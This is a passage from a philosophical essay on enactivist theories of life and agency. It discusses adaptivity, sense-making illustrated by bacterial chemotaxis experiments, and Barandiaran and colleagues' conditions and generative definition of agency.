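| Alternates between 10 minutes at 0.8 and 10 minutes at 1.2 | Store swings between 5 and 3 | Dies after 30 minutes | No |
| Raises intake when the store is falling and below 4 | Store falls for 5 minutes, then grows | Store falls for about 3 minutes, then grows | Yes |

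The version that only registers the fall monitors but does not regulate, so it is no better off than the version that registers nothing. The version that alternates changes its intake, but on a timetable that ignores the store. It survives when it uses 1 unit a minute because the timetable happens to suit those conditions. To be adaptive, the organism has to use its monitoring to guide its regulation.

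Surviving for longer doesn't make an organism more adaptive. If all five versions used 1.3 units a minute, the one with a constant intake of 1.2 would last 50 minutes and the adaptive one only 42, because the adaptive one starts with a lower intake and can't raise it above 1.2. The constant high intake makes the organism robust, meaning that it tolerates disturbances without detecting where they lead or acting to prevent it. Someone who only recorded how long each version lived could easily pick the wrong one as adaptive. To identify the adaptive one, she would have to vary the conditions and see whether the organism's response followed the change in its prospects.

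The modeller set the limit of 0 in this example, so the example illustrates how a system can distinguish tendencies but doesn't give the organism a norm of its own. The organism would have one only if the fuel drove the processes that make up the organism, so that they actually stopped when the fuel ran out.

### Robust organisms

Barandiaran and Moreno use "robustness" more broadly, for maintaining an organisation through disturbances by any means. They distinguish simple buffering, structural stability and regulation by an adaptive subsystem. A hurricane or a candle flame has only buffering, so it can last through a certain range of conditions but can't do anything about new ones. In a structurally stable system, the processes that build the system also compensate for disturbances, so regulation isn't separate from what is regulated. Barandiaran and Moreno think this is what Maturana and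 Varela meant by the conservation of autopoiesis.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard drew a similar contrast, which *Life as Plasmas* adopts. A candle flame keeps itself burning, but it can't change how it burns to reach better conditions. Bickhard called this *simple self-maintenance*. A system with *recursive self-maintenance* switches between processes as conditions change, as a bacterium does when it changes direction.

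The nearest living example of robustness without adaptivity may be *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. Its surroundings hardly vary and supply the energy and materials it needs, and it has lost most of its mechanisms for adapting. Barandiaran and Moreno say that it is alive, because it still produces itself and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but that it isn't an adaptive agent. They add that all present-day organisms have some adaptivity, so *Buchnera* is probably best described as having very little rather than none.

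*Buchnera* makes Thompson's stronger conclusion harder to accept. If an organism lost its last adaptive mechanism while its host kept it supplied, it would presumably go on growing and dividing, and a microbiologist would have little reason to declare it dead. Di Paolo can accept that it is alive, because his objection requires only that it would no longer evaluate its surroundings.

### Recursion, stress and illness

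The processes that regulate a system can also break down, and other processes can regulate them. Suppose that the organism raises its intake with a pump that burns out if it runs at 1.2 for more than ten minutes. A burnt-out pump wouldn't kill an organism with a full store and a low rate of use, but it would leave the organism unable to respond to the next shortage. A second process could prevent this by detecting that the pump was heating up and slowing it down in time. Adaptivity can therefore have many layers, each with its own way of failing.

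*Extended Life* criticizes the original theory of autopoiesis for not even raising questions about illness or fatigue. These questions don't arise because a sick animal produces itself just as a healthy one does until it dies. Adaptivity allows for conditions between perfect health and death. If the organism uses 1 unit a minute and can take in up to 1.2, it has 0.2 to spare. If an infection raises its use to 1.15, it can still hold its store steady, but only by running the pump at almost full capacity, and it has just 0.05 to spare. A further increase of 0.1, which it could have coped with before the infection, would now eventually kill it.

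On this account, an organism is under stress when its regulation is working near its limit, and ill when its capacity to regulate has shrunk. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, had described illness similarly, as a narrowing of the range of conditions an organism can tolerate. Stress and illness are both bad for the organism while it is alive, and it may recover from either.

### The time-reversal argument

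Di Paolo also used adaptivity to explain why an organism's activity has a direction in time. Conservation has no such direction, because if an organism stayed intact from noon to one o'clock, a film of that hour would show it intact throughout, whether played forwards or backwards. But reversing the film would turn each tendency towards the viability boundary into a tendency away from it, and the organism's response would come before the danger that prompted it. The organism can therefore be described as adaptive only when the film is played forwards.

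This argument works for definitions but is less convincing about physical systems. Metabolism turns sugar into waste and heat, so a film of even the simplest metabolism would look wrong in reverse, but so would a film of a burning candle. Having a direction in time is therefore not enough to distinguish adaptive systems from other systems that use energy. Adaptive systems differ because what they do now depends on which way they are heading.

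### Whether regulation needs a subsystem of its own

Di Paolo's definition attributes regulation to the system without specifying which part regulates. Barandiaran and Moreno think there must be such a part. They argue that whatever distinguishes and counteracts a tendency must differ in its dynamics from what it acts on. An adaptive system therefore needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes that build the system.

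One of Barandiaran and Moreno's examples is the lac operon, a genetic switch in the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* normally feeds on glucose. When glucose is scarce and another sugar, lactose, is plentiful, the lactose switches on dormant genes that direct the cell to make what it needs to break lactose down. The genes aren't steps in the metabolism they alter, so they can change state without disrupting it. Barandiaran and Moreno think complex organisms need this sort of arrangement. The more complex an organisation becomes, the more easily it falls apart, and structural stability can't hold it together across a wide range of conditions.

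A case without a subsystem shows why one might want this requirement. Suppose the organism has no pump, and fuel diffuses in through its membrane at a rate of 0.2 × (10 − *S*) units a minute, where *S* is the size of its store. When *S* is 5, it takes in 1 unit a minute, exactly what it uses. If the store drops to 4, intake rises to 1.2, and if the store grows to 6, intake falls to 0.8. Either way, the store returns to 5. This happens only because fuel flows in faster when there is less of it inside, though the organism seems to be counteracting its own decline.

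Di Paolo could reply that diffusion doesn't distinguish tendencies, since intake is 1.2 when the store is at 4, whether the store was falling or rising a moment ago. This reply excludes diffusion, but applied strictly it may also exclude the lac operon, which responds to the sugars that are present and not to whether the cell is running out of fuel. One could relax the test by counting the presence or absence of a sugar as a sign of where the cell is heading. But then diffusion must be excluded for another reason, and Barandiaran and Moreno's is that no process in the organism distinguishes one tendency from another.

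Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, seem to take the opposite view a year later. They say in a footnote that adaptive modulation must be emergent and can't belong to a subsystem in charge of regulation, "a kind of central controller", and that this seems to be a matter of logical necessity. A subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state and organisation, constrains the agent from outside, even if it is physically inside. Only modulation that involves the whole system can be sensitive to the norms that the system defines.

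The adaptive organism in the table has this problem. It raises its intake only when its store drops below 4, a threshold the modeller chose. If the organism changed so that it needed at least 4.5 units to survive, it would die before the regulator acted. The regulator would still work as designed, but its standard would no longer be the organism's.

This is a good argument against fixed regulators, but it doesn't rule out all regulatory subsystems. The threshold could rise and fall with the organism's needs even if the regulator were a distinct part. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves describe bacteria as using a specialised subsystem for sensing and movement, which metabolism modulates. Barandiaran and Moreno require only relative decoupling within an integrated system. Both accounts therefore allow a regulator that varies independently enough to respond to the rest of the system but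 is still influenced by what it regulates. The footnote's wording is too strong if it means that no such part can exist.

### Whether a system senses its viability boundary

Beer and colleagues object to the idea that an adaptive system senses where its viability boundary lies, though Di Paolo's definition could suggest this. Their glider can't detect the outer cells that help to fix its boundary, and they cite earlier work in which simulated agents behaved adaptively without sensing the limits of their viability. An agent may not even need to sense its essential variables, such as its energy reserves, as long as it can sense something that varies with them, though its behaviour may then be more fragile.

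The organism in the table doesn't sense its boundary either. It compares two fuel levels and checks whether the store is below 4, but nothing in it registers that it will die at 0. The definition can still apply if "distinguishing" tendencies means responding differently to them, which doesn't require detecting the boundary.

Human breathing relies on a substitute that usually works but can fail. The urge to breathe comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide in the blood and much less from falling oxygen. Normally the two go together, so a person who holds her breath feels an urge to breathe long before she is in danger. But if she walks into a room full of nitrogen, she goes on breathing out carbon dioxide as usual and can lose consciousness without feeling short of breath.

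This looks awkward for Di Paolo, because the person in the nitrogen is much like a falling body that can't detect the ground. Her self-production continues until it fails, and only an onlooker recognises the danger. He can answer by separating the norm from the evaluation, as he did in his objection to Weber and Varela. The nitrogen is bad by a norm that comes from her own organisation, even though she doesn't evaluate it as bad. Adaptivity lets her evaluate what affects her survival only as far as her body can register it, and she can be mistaken about the rest.

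## Sense-making and the bacterium that swims towards sugar

Enactivists call the kind of evaluation that adaptivity makes possible "sense-making". Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, describe it as conduct in relation to the significance that things have for an organism because of its autonomy. On their account, an organism that has to keep itself going thereby establishes a perspective from which encounters with its surroundings count as good, bad or neutral. Such a perspective needn't involve experience. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, considers whether single cells are conscious and prefers the view that sense-making doesn't require consciousness.

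Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, distinguishes three aspects of sense-making, which also structure his discussions in *Mind in Life*. The organism is open to its environment, conditions there have a positive or negative value relative to its norms, and it takes a direction in response. His standard example is a bacterium that detects sugar, which is good for it, and swims to where there is more.

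Thompson's account did not include adaptivity at first. In the 2004 paper, he argued from autopoiesis to cognition in five steps: autopoiesis is the organisation of minimal life; it produces a self; a self brings with it a world of its own; the emergence of a self and its world is sense-making; and sense-making is cognition. None of these steps requires the organism to register whether its conditions are improving. After Di Paolo objected, Thompson added adaptivity to his account in *Mind in Life* (2007). In 2008, he and Stapleton stated that autopoiesis and adaptivity are jointly sufficient for sense-making.

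One of Thompson's reasons for the change came from chemistry. *Patterns of Life* (Varela 1997) reports that Pier Luigi Luisi's group had made microscopic droplets containing a reaction that produces the molecules of the droplets' own boundary. Thompson accepts that such systems can produce and repair their boundaries. But they have no metabolism inside, so although they are individuals, they can't adjust to their surroundings as bacteria do and don't make sense of anything.

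The philosopher Albert Newen concluded that adaptivity is the crucial property for cognition and that autopoiesis is only a background condition. Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, answers that adaptivity is a "complexification" of autopoiesis, because an adaptive cell regulates its own self-production. This seems right as a description of adaptivity, but whether a bacterium's swimming is an example of it depends on how the swimming works.

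### Sugar and the surplus of signification

Varela observed that biologists describe a bacterium in a sucrose gradient in two ways. They can describe how sucrose affects the membrane, how viscous the liquid is and how the flagella (the rotating filaments that drive the cell) push against it. They can also say that the bacterium is feeding. The first description uses physics and chemistry that apply to any object, while the second makes sense only because there is a bacterium. Varela thought biologists switch between the two so easily that they overlook what the second adds.

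He called this addition a "surplus of signification" and identified it with the difference between an organism's environment and its world. Physics and chemistry still limit what that world can be like. Sucrose has to be able to form a gradient and get across a membrane before it can be food for anything. Thompson stresses this because critics have suspected enactivists of claiming that the organism creates its surroundings. He holds that the physical world already has structure, and that the organism gives value to parts of it.

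According to Varela, sucrose is significant as food only when a bacterium swims up the sucrose gradient and its metabolism uses the molecule to keep itself going. Taken literally, this requires the bacterium to swim, but many bacteria can't swim and still feed on sugar. Sugar must therefore be food because the bacterium's metabolism uses it.

A molecule is food only in relation to an organism, just as petrol is fuel only in relation to an engine. Varela again distinguishes the two cases by self-production, since an engine doesn't use petrol to build itself.

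Varela thought that an organism's world comes from "breakdowns" in its autopoiesis, which range from a small change in the concentration of some chemical inside it to a rupture of its boundary. Each breakdown prompts the organism to act on what it lacks. If bacteria find sugar this way, a shortage inside the cell should affect which way it swims.

### How *E. coli* swims up a gradient

Biologists know most about how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims. It has several flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, as seen from behind the cell, they form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight run of about a second. When one or more of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

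The cell delays its next tumble while the sugar concentration is rising. It can't steer towards the sugar, but its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down, so over many runs it drifts up the gradient. Thompson describes bacteria as tumbling until they hit on a direction in which the nutrient increases. This makes the process sound more decisive than it is, because a cell often sets off in a bad direction and keeps going for a run of normal length.

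To swim towards sugar, the cell has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this with *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into liquid with a different but uniform concentration of an attractant, so a cell had no gradient to detect from one end of its body to the other. After a sudden increase, the cells swam smoothly for a while, as though they were heading up a gradient, and then went back to normal.

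The comparison depends on receptors in the cell's membrane, which work as follows:

1. When no attractant is bound to the receptors, an enzyme attached to them is active. It puts phosphate groups on a small protein, which travels to the flagellar motors and makes them turn clockwise. The cell tumbles.
2. When an attractant binds, the enzyme becomes less active. Less of the signal reaches the motors, so the run continues.
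3. Two other enzymes adjust the receptors more slowly. One adds small chemical tags called methyl groups, and the other removes them. Removal slows down when the enzyme in step 1 is less active, so the tags build up after an attractant binds.
4. The extra tags make the enzyme in step 1 active again, even though the attractant is still bound. The cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

Binding therefore depends on the present concentration, while the number of tags depends on the recent past. The tags act as a short memory.

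In a simplified model, let *c* be the concentration and *m* the cell's memory of it, and suppose that *m* closes half of its gap with *c* every second. The cell delays tumbling when *c* is greater than *m*. If the cell has been at a concentration of 10 for some time, *m* is also 10. When it enters water at 14, the difference is 4 and its run gets longer. If it stays there, the difference falls to 2 after one second and 1 after two, and the cell is soon tumbling as usual. A cell arriving at 12 extends its run if it came from water at 10, but not if it came from water at 14.

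The cell thus responds to a direction of change, as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires. But the change is in the concentration of a chemical outside the cell. The four steps include no way for the cell to detect whether its own reserves are rising or falling.

### Attractants that the cell cannot use

In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that separated attraction from feeding. He put the open end of a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, and later counted how many bacteria had swum in. Mutants that had lost the ability to metabolise galactose, a sugar, still swam towards it. Normal *E. coli* also swam towards fucose, which resembles galactose but which they can't use as food. Adler also found chemicals that the bacteria metabolised well but that didn't attract them, and mutants that could feed on galactose but no longer swam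 towards it. He concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves, rather than any benefit the chemicals provide.

The enactivists' example of a bacterium swimming towards sucrose is a poor one for K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which lacks the genes to take in and break down sucrose. A 1973 survey by Adler and two colleagues listed the sugars that attract *E. coli* most strongly, including glucose, galactose, ribose and maltose but not sucrose. Some wild strains do feed on sucrose, and this difference between strains supports Varela's claim that sucrose is food only relative to an organism. But galactose would be a better example of swimming towards food, as would the amino acid aspartate, which Thompson also mentions.

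But aspartate raises the same difficulty as galactose. Chemists can add a methyl group to aspartate, making a molecule that *E. coli* can't metabolise but that binds to the same receptor. The bacteria swim towards this molecule too. If swimming up the gradient is how the cell evaluates aspartate as good, it seems to evaluate the molecule it can't use as good in the same way.

An enactivist can answer, as in the case of the person breathing nitrogen, that the cell has made a mistake by the norm of its own metabolism. The cell can only make such a mistake if that norm exists, so the experiment could even count in favour of the enactive account.

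This works less well for the mutants. When a cell loses the ability to metabolise galactose, galactose stops being good for it, but the cell still swims towards it. Its standard of behaviour stays the same while its needs change, which is the problem Barandiaran and colleagues raised about regulators with fixed norms. One can still say that the receptor is there to find food, but the obvious reason for saying so is that it helped the cell's ancestors find food, and that reason relies on natural selection instead of the cell's present self-maintenance.

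Even in *E. coli*, swimming isn't completely separate from metabolism. Cells that grow with plenty of glucose make fewer flagella, so being well fed affects how much they can swim. The state of the metabolism does regulate behaviour this way, though over a much longer time than a run or a tumble.

### Taxis that depends on metabolism

Other evidence ties swimming more closely to feeding. Di Paolo and Thompson draw on *More than One Way to Sense Chemicals*, a 2001 review by Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin, for three findings:

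- In some species, chemicals that the cell can't metabolise fail to attract it, although they excite its sensors in the same way as the nutrients they resemble.
- If something blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the bacteria stop swimming towards that attractant but still swim towards others.
- If another chemical that the bacteria can metabolise is present, they stop swimming towards any of the attractants studied.

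The second finding rules out general poisoning as the explanation, because the bacteria could still swim and follow other chemicals. They stopped following only the chemical they could no longer use. The third finding fits the idea that a cell with enough of one nutrient gains little from another.

*E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the reactions by which the cell obtains energy. Aer can guide the cell towards oxygen because of oxygen's effect on those reactions. A single bacterium can therefore have both metabolism-independent taxis, in which it responds to external chemicals regardless of their effect on its metabolism, and metabolism-dependent taxis, in which it responds to that effect.

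Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo investigated the second kind in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010). They simulated a simple cell whose metabolism is a cycle of reactions that promote their own continuation and need a constant supply of material. The state of this metabolism influences how often the cell tumbles. As Di Paolo and Thompson report, the simulated cell swam towards resources and away from chemicals that inhibited its metabolism. It stopped following a gradient when resources were abundant, and it stopped swimming towards a resource when something blocked the metabolism of that resource. Its behaviour also reflected its history and the combined effect of several chemicals.

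The researchers didn't have to program these responses separately. If a resource speeds up metabolism, swimming towards more of it improves the cell's condition, so the run continues. If the metabolism is already running as fast as it can, more of the resource makes no difference and the cell doesn't favour any direction. A poison slows the metabolism, so the cell tumbles and is likely to leave, even if it has no receptor for that poison.

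The model shows that a simple link between metabolism and movement is enough to produce these patterns, but not that real bacteria produce them in the same way. Di Paolo and Thompson would say that the simulated cell illustrates sense-making without being an instance of it.

*Behavioral Metabolution* (2012), by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, uses the same kind of model to study evolution. Suppose a cell meets a chemical that its ancestors never encountered and that happens to activate a new metabolic pathway. A cell guided by its metabolism can stay near the chemical without waiting for a receptor to evolve. Staying there exposes it to more of the chemical, which makes the new pathway more likely to last. Egbert and his colleagues describe this as an evaluation that the organism makes on the spot.

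In *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), Egbert compared the two strategies and found that basic forms of each fail to keep the cell alive in certain situations. These failures result from what each strategy responds to.

| Situation | Cell guided only by chemicals outside | Cell guided only by its metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| A useless chemical resembles food | Swims towards it | Ignores it |
| A usable chemical is new to the species | Ignores it if no receptor fits | Swims towards it |
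| The cell already has all it can use | Keeps climbing the gradient | Stops climbing |
| The cell needs two nutrients and has run out of one | Can still follow the other | Can't tell where there is more of the other |

In the last case, the metabolism has stalled because it lacks one nutrient, so extra amounts of the other have no effect on it, although a receptor would still detect them. Egbert found that a simple switch between the two strategies could be enough to combine them effectively, which makes it less surprising that *E. coli* has both.

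For the enactive account, the difference between the strategies matters more than which one does better. Metabolism-dependent taxis follows the cell's needs as they change, so there is good reason to say it follows a norm of the cell's own. Metabolism-independent taxis follows an indicator of those needs, even when the indicator no longer tracks them. Varela's idea that a breakdown prompts the organism to act fits metabolism-dependent taxis much better, since a well-fed *E. coli* will swim up an aspartate gradient without any internal breakdown.

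### Selected machinery and meaning without content

Someone might object that neither kind of taxis involves any evaluation, because receptors, phosphate groups and motors do what chemistry makes them do, and they are there because they helped earlier bacteria to reproduce. But even if natural selection explains why the machinery exists, it doesn't follow that nothing is good or bad for the cell. A link between metabolism and movement could evolve by selection and still make the cell's behaviour depend on how well it is currently maintaining itself. Whether a history of selection is itself a better source of norms is a larger dispute.

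The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related objection to *Mind in Life*. He argued that sense-making doesn't require autonomy in Thompson's sense, and that even large molecules can be agents, such as motor proteins, which carry freight along filaments inside the cell, and enzymes that check copied DNA for errors. Thompson replied that these molecules don't produce or maintain themselves, and that agency requires more than orderly behaviour, since otherwise planets orbiting the sun would be agents. He didn't deny that biologists can usefully treat an organism as if someone had designed it, but he objected that this leaves out patterns that come from the organism's own dynamics.

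Chemotaxis gives some support to both sides. Treating the aspartate receptor as a device for finding aspartate explains very well why the bacterium also swims towards a molecule that mimics it. But without considering metabolism, it would be hard to explain why blocking some bacteria's use of one nutrient makes them ignore only that nutrient.

Newen objected on different grounds, arguing that an organism has norms only if it contains representations of its goals, and that without them there are only mechanisms. Thompson disagreed, because he thinks some mechanisms are organised in a way that makes them normative. He thinks the norm is a relation between the organism and its environment, so one shouldn't expect to find it inside the cell as the content of a representation.

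The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are enactivists who also reject representations in simple minds, but they doubt that it is appropriate to speak of meaning there. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that a state has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. It isn't enough for the state to vary reliably with something else. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings don't represent the tree as being any particular age. The same applies to the methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors, whose number varies with the sugar concentration a few seconds earlier. They only have to affect the cell's motors in the right way, which they can do without representing how much sugar there was.

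This is a good reason to be careful with the word "sense-making", which suggests that the bacterium interprets something. It is a weaker objection to the account itself. Galactose can be good for a bacterium without the bacterium representing it as good, or as anything else. Thompson's answer to Newen already commits him to norms that don't depend on content. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, he also concedes that a bacterium engages in sense-making but isn't cognitive, if being cognitive means being directed at objects that have more to them than currently appears. Elsewhere he uses "cognitive" in a broad sense that includes bacteria, so the disagreement over that word is partly about usage.

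Philosophers still disagree about what directs the bacterium at sugar. Hutto favours teleosemiotics, which explains how organisms respond to particular things by what their ancestors' responses were selected for, without attributing content to them. In *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, Hutto (2011) brings this view together with Thompson's and argues for following Thompson on basic minds. Thompson welcomed the attempt but said that teleosemiotics would have to stop treating selection as an outside force acting on passive organisms. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) would go further and replace teleosemiotics with the autopoietic theory of living beings. They question the supposed features of "Ur-intentionality", the basic, contentless directedness that Hutto and Glenda Satne had proposed as the origin of content.

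The bacterium's response to the imitation of aspartate helps to distinguish these positions. If we appeal to its history of selection, we can easily say that the bacterium is directed at aspartate and has missed it. Its metabolism explains why reaching aspartate would have been good for it, but doesn't by itself explain why the response to the imitation counts as an attempt to reach aspartate. To explain that from the cell's present organisation, an enactivist would have to show that the receptors' activity usually helps to maintain the cell, and that this is enough to give the response a target. That is plausible in a habitat that contains aspartate, but much less plausible for a mutant that has never been able to use what it swims towards.

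### Whether the organism or the environment sets the direction

Sugar also acts on the bacterium. The philosopher Donn Welton argued that sucrose controls the cell's swimming from outside and draws the cell into a certain rhythm of behaviour, which is why sucrose counts as an attractant. Thompson agreed, and recalled that he had worried about this since he was a graduate student. When he and Varela were writing *The Embodied Mind*, Varela would write that the organism enacts its world, and Thompson would change the subject of the sentence to the coupling between organism and environment.

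He still thinks the organism's part is different, because the organism can alter how it is coupled to its surroundings in a way that the surroundings typically can't, much as a gliding bird uses the wind. A bacterium does this when it cuts a run short. The sugar affects when the cell tumbles, but it doesn't adjust its own behaviour according to how the encounter is going.

In *Facing life*, McGann finds a deeper tension in how enactivists describe living bodies. In one description, a living thing is a closed unity that sets itself apart from its environment, and its need to preserve that unity is the source of value. In the other, it is so involved with its environment that the direction it takes there characterises it. McGann traces the two descriptions to the distinction between a cell's organisation, which is closed, and its physical structure, which has to stay open.

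McGann prefers to emphasise direction. On this view, the bacterium encounters sugar as "this way", much as the balance organs in a person's inner ear orient her posture to gravity. It doesn't sort the world into food and everything else. This is close to what the receptors do, since they have no general category of food, and the cell responds only by changing how long it keeps going.

A bacterium climbing a gradient of imitation aspartate is just like one climbing a gradient of real aspartate if we describe it only as something with a direction. But if we describe it as a unity that has to maintain itself, it gains nothing from the climb, because the imitation is useless to it. McGann thinks the tension between these descriptions can't be resolved and doesn't try to resolve it, but he does say that the cell's orientation is in line with its needs. Those needs come from its self-maintenance,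 so direction alone can't explain why the bacterium would have done better to swim somewhere else.

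## Three conditions for agency and the definition built on them

A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient seems to be doing something, while one that drifts on a current does not. Enactivists call the first an agent. When Barandiaran and colleagues set out to define the term in 2009, they found that most existing definitions relied on intuition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for instance, defined an agent in their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The biologist Stuart Kauffman defined an agent as a system that can act on its own behalf.

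Nobody can apply such definitions without already knowing what counts as perceiving or acting. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition, one would have to decide whether its thermometer perceives and its switch acts, which is no easier. With Russell and Norvig's wording, the answer can also depend on how someone views the system.

Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They expect this description to be uncontroversial and draw three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for agency in its most basic form.

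### Individuality

A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because someone who works there groups them together. Other things are held together physically, as a planetary system is by gravity and a clock is by screws and hooks. Barandiaran and colleagues think that physical unity still doesn't settle what belongs to the clock as a clock, because that depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. They borrow a distinction from Jonas, who held that people lend an artefact its identity, whereas an organism owns its identity.

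They also argue that an agent can't get its boundary from an observer. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw her boundary, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they require an agent to define its own identity and thereby distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing the network and membrane that set it apart.

The regress shows less than they want it to, because it rules out only that every agent gets its boundary from an observer, not that some do. If a person marks herself off as an individual and then draws a boundary around a machine, the regress stops with her. Excluding the machine requires the further premise that all agents are individuals in the same way.

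### Interactional asymmetry

An agent must also be a source of activity and not merely undergo what happens to it. One way to measure this is by energy. Kauffman, as well as Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, proposed that an agent gathers and channels the energy it uses to act. A cell spends energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when water floods in and bursts it.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply with the example of a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly, yet gliding towards a perch seems to be an action. If we say that the wing movements cause the flight, "cause" no longer means supplying most of the energy.

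Another way is to measure statistical influence. If changes inside a system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them, the system seems to control the interaction. These measures usually assume that the statistics of the data stay constant over time and that the interactions are only weakly nonlinear, which is often false. They also have trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls. Gravity and the air determine nearly the whole descent in both cases. The two differ for a split second at the edge, which a statistical measure would probably miss without data from many almost identical dives and falls.

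Barandiaran and colleagues therefore give up on causation and define the asymmetry as modulation. They use three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*; *T*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment and *t* is time. *F* gives the rate at which the agent's state changes, and *G* does the same for the environment. Both rates depend on both states, so the first two equations are symmetric between the agent and the environment. *Q* stands for the conditions and constraints on their interaction, including constraints inside each of them. The third equation introduces the asymmetry. In it, *p* is a subset of those conditions, Δ*p* is a change in *p*, and *H* describes how that change depends on the agent's state. The third equation applies only during the interval *T*, since an agent doesn't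 have to modulate its coupling all the time.

Before the dive, *Q* includes the solid ground under the diver's feet. Her muscle movements are changes in *S*, and the loss of contact with the ground that they cause is Δ*p*. From then on, *F* and *G* describe a free fall. If she had made the same movements in a field, she would only have hopped forwards, so the effect of her movements also depends on the rest of *Q*.

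Modulation distinguishes the diver from someone blown over the edge by a gust of wind, but not from someone who misjudges a step, because that person's own leg also takes them off the ground. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that the second condition doesn't fully capture how an action aims at an outcome.

### Normativity

The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body and uses her own energy. It also modulates her interaction with a cup she is holding, but nobody would call it her action. Barandiaran and colleagues explain that the tremor isn't governed by any norm of hers. Modulation counts as regulation only when the system does it to satisfy a norm, and can therefore succeed or fail.

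They assume that the tremor meets the second condition, but this is doubtful on their own account. They say elsewhere that an agent acts as a whole, and that an isolated local mechanism must not drive it. A malfunctioning brain circuit seems to be such a mechanism.

Their verdicts on five cases are as follows.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
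|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to a particular interaction. The cell that takes in water passively might be an agent when it pumps ions, and the kitten certainly does other things by itself. Warmth is good for the kitten by its own body's norm, but its mother provides the warmth.

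Other norms seem to come from outside the individual. In *Situated Agency*, McGann uses Erik Rietveld's example of a tailor who cuts cloth according to the garment, the fabric, the fashion of the day and the practices of her trade. McGann argues that a goal need not lie within the agent's skin, and that agency arises between agents and their surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for social norms, but hold that the individual adopts them and then succeeds or fails. This explains how the tailor can be the one who makes the mistake, but not how a badly cut sleeve could be a mistake by a norm that comes from her own organisation.

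### The generative definition

With the conditions alone, a scientist could classify cases, but she wouldn't know what kind of organisation produces an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues add what they call a generative definition to fill this gap. In brief, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment, by norms that its own viability conditions establish. In full, a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if it meets two requirements:

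1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*.
   - 1.1. *S* stands out from other processes as a network in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. In isolation from the network, any of these processes would tend to run down or stop.
   - 1.2. *E* consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect *S* and that *S* affects.
   - 1.3. *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* specifies and which in turn depend on *E*.
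2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively.
   - 2.1. To modulate *C* is to alter the constraints that determine the coupling, in a way that depends on *S*.
   - 2.2. The modulation is adaptive if the change in *C* contributes to maintaining some of the processes that constitute *S*.

The individuality condition follows from 1.1, which combines operational closure with precariousness. Normativity follows from 1.1 and 1.3 together. The processes run down without one another and need certain outside conditions, so some changes threaten the network and others help keep it going. Interactional asymmetry follows from the second requirement, because the system's own organisation determines how the coupling changes.

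None of these clauses uses the notion of an agent, so the definition isn't circular. The definition also doesn't mention chemistry, so it allows for agents made of habits. Clause 1.2 has to be read generously, though, because the sun affects a plant but the plant doesn't affect the sun. Read strictly, the clause excludes the sun from the plant's environment, although it includes the light that the leaves absorb.

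Enactivists have kept the definition with few changes. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) reports the version in a 2017 book by Di Paolo and two co-authors, which has the same conditions but calls the first "self-individuation".

### Lucky contributions and failed actions

Clause 2.2 requires only that a change in the coupling help to maintain something in the system. This is weaker than Di Paolo's 2005 definition of adaptivity, which requires the system to distinguish where it is heading.

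Suppose the person with the tremor is stranded in the cold, and the heat from her trembling muscles helps keep her alive. Her body meets the first requirement. The tremor changes how she interacts with her surroundings, the change depends on the state of her body, and it contributes to maintaining her. Read literally, the definition now counts her as an agent with respect to her trembling. But she would have trembled in the same way in a heatwave. Shivering is different, since the body starts it in response to cold and stops it when warm again.

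Fulda's description of purposive behaviour in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* captures this difference. A purposive system would have acted differently if its goal had required it. For example, if a gazelle had turned left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left too. Shivering passes this test, but the tremor fails it. A thermostat also passes, so the test can't replace the first requirement, but it could replace clause 2.2.

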